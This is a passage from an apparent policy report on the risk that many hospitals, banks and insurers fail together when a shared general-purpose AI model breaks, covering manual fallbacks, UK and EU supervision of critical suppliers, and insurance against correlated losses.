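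Plans to fall back on manual work are especially likely to become unworkable. Suppose staff need 3 minutes to check an AI summary and 15 minutes to write one themselves. A hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day needs 50 hours of staff time a day with the model and 250 without it. If it has kept only enough staff for checking, it can write only 200 summaries a day by hand and has to choose which patients go without.

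The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has proposed that firms keep the ability to provide AI-enabled services manually. In its response, AI Standards Lab objected that using AI may erode the skills this requires, and cited a 2025 observational study from a gastroenterology journal. Regular practice could slow any such loss, but it takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

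There is little direct evidence of how well organisations recover when they lose a general-purpose model. In January 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA were not running AI-specific stress tests, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). The trade association UK Finance reported that later in the year the Bank was considering AI scenarios for its cyber and operational tests, emphasising disruption at many firms at once. Tully and colleagues measured how quickly hospitals' computer systems returned after the CrowdStrike failure, but not how well staff managed without them.

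A useful exercise would switch off the model without warning and record how much work staff completed, how many mistakes they made and how long the backlog lasted. Several organisations would need to do it on the same day, because two hospitals, for example, may be counting on the same temporary staff. An exercise for silent degradation would give staff some faulty summaries and measure how long they took to stop trusting the model.

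### Supervising shared suppliers

Few banks can make an AI supplier change anything, but regulators sometimes can. In November 2026 the Bank of England said advances in AI were contributing to deeper links across the financial system through shared technologies and providers.

The UK supervises some of these suppliers through its critical third parties regime. Under *Part XVIII Recognised investment exchanges, clearing houses, CSDs and other parties* of the UK's financial services law, the Treasury can designate a supplier only if it believes that disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can then require the supplier to test its response to severe scenarios, assess itself, accept expert reviews and report incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now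 Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026).

The UK's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle (HM Treasury, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine designated firms.

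Some of the designated cloud companies sell access to general-purpose models, but the regime covers only the services that regulators consider systemic for finance. Designating a cloud company therefore does not necessarily bring the models on its platform under supervision. The regime could help with a data-centre failure that stops several models, but might not cover a bad update to one of them.

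Parliament's Treasury Committee had wanted the government to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. It welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). A non-binding review for the FCA by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, suggested strengthening the FCA's powers under the regime. PYMNTS reports that this could extend the FCA's oversight of major AI developers.

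Designating a supplier as critical can also create false confidence. In a letter published in Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), a minister stresses that designation implies no judgement about the quality, security or reliability of a supplier's services. Financial firms remain responsible for their own fallbacks. From 2027 they will also have to give regulators more detail about their suppliers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. This may help reveal hidden dependence on the same model.

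The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to test their technology, report serious incidents and manage the risks from suppliers. Shelby notes that these requirements cover AI systems that support a financial service. European authorities can also oversee critical suppliers directly. They had designated 19 by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026).

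The EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" includes harm that can spread at scale through products built on a powerful general-purpose model. The Act requires providers of such models to assess and reduce these risks, test the models against attack, protect them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It singles out loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not single out simultaneous failure of ordinary services, although providers also have to look for other systemic risks.

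Shelby argues that a gap remains between the rules on trustworthy AI and those on keeping services running. Different teams in a firm usually handle the two sets of rules and rarely share a list of the systems they cover. One team may approve a model as fair and accurate while the team responsible for continuity does not know that an important service depends on it.

To close the gap, Shelby proposes that firms list every AI component behind each important service, rate how hard it would be to replace, and set limits on wrong answers as well as on downtime. Firms would also add up their dependence on each provider, because several minor uses of one model can together be critical. Shelby illustrates the proposal with three invented cases but does not test it in a firm. The proposal also leaves two problems unsolved. Firms can't easily monitor a model whose workings the provider hides, and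 no firm can measure how its failures coincide with those of others. AI Standards Lab suggests that supervisors consider monitoring coinciding failures across the sector.

The two financial regimes do not cover hospitals or power companies, even when those organisations use the same model as a bank. A financial regulator might learn that a model has failed at ten banks but not that it has also failed at ten hospitals. UK oversight began only in July 2026, so there has been little time to find out whether it reduces disruption even in finance. Supervision may occasionally cause disruption too. UK Finance warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could affect many firms at once.

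### Insurance

Insurance can help an organisation pay for the consequences of a failure, but it does not prevent one. It works best when few customers claim in the same year, because the premiums of the others cover the losses. It works less well when customers rely on the same model, because one failure could lead many of them to claim at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 organisations, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing £1 million when its AI fails. Claims average £10 million a year. If the failures are independent, claims exceed £20 million in fewer than two years in a thousand. If all the organisations use one model and fail with it, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs access to 50 times as much money. Even if only a tenth of each organisation's risk comes from the shared model, claims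 still reach £1 billion about once in a thousand years.

Insurers usually reduce the risk of many claims at once by covering customers in different places or industries. That works for floods, but much less well for the failure of a model used in every country and sector. An insurer can instead cap its payments for any one event, or exclude losses caused by the failure of a common supplier. Both keep the insurer solvent by leaving customers with little or no cover for a simultaneous failure. An insurer could still reduce the risk to customers indirectly by charging less to those with a tested fallback.

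Insurers may also depend on the same models as their customers. Blier-Wong describes how a shared model could lead several insurers to misjudge a type of building, or to treat a threat of legal action as a lawsuit already filed. Correcting the model could then lead them all to raise their reserves or withdraw cover from the same region at the same time. The financial effects would vary between insurers, because they cover different risks and adapt the model differently.

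Blier-Wong notes that insurers who use a provider's model to read claim documents may be unable to process claims during an outage. The same outage could stop a hospital or bank from working and delay the insurance payment meant to help it recover.
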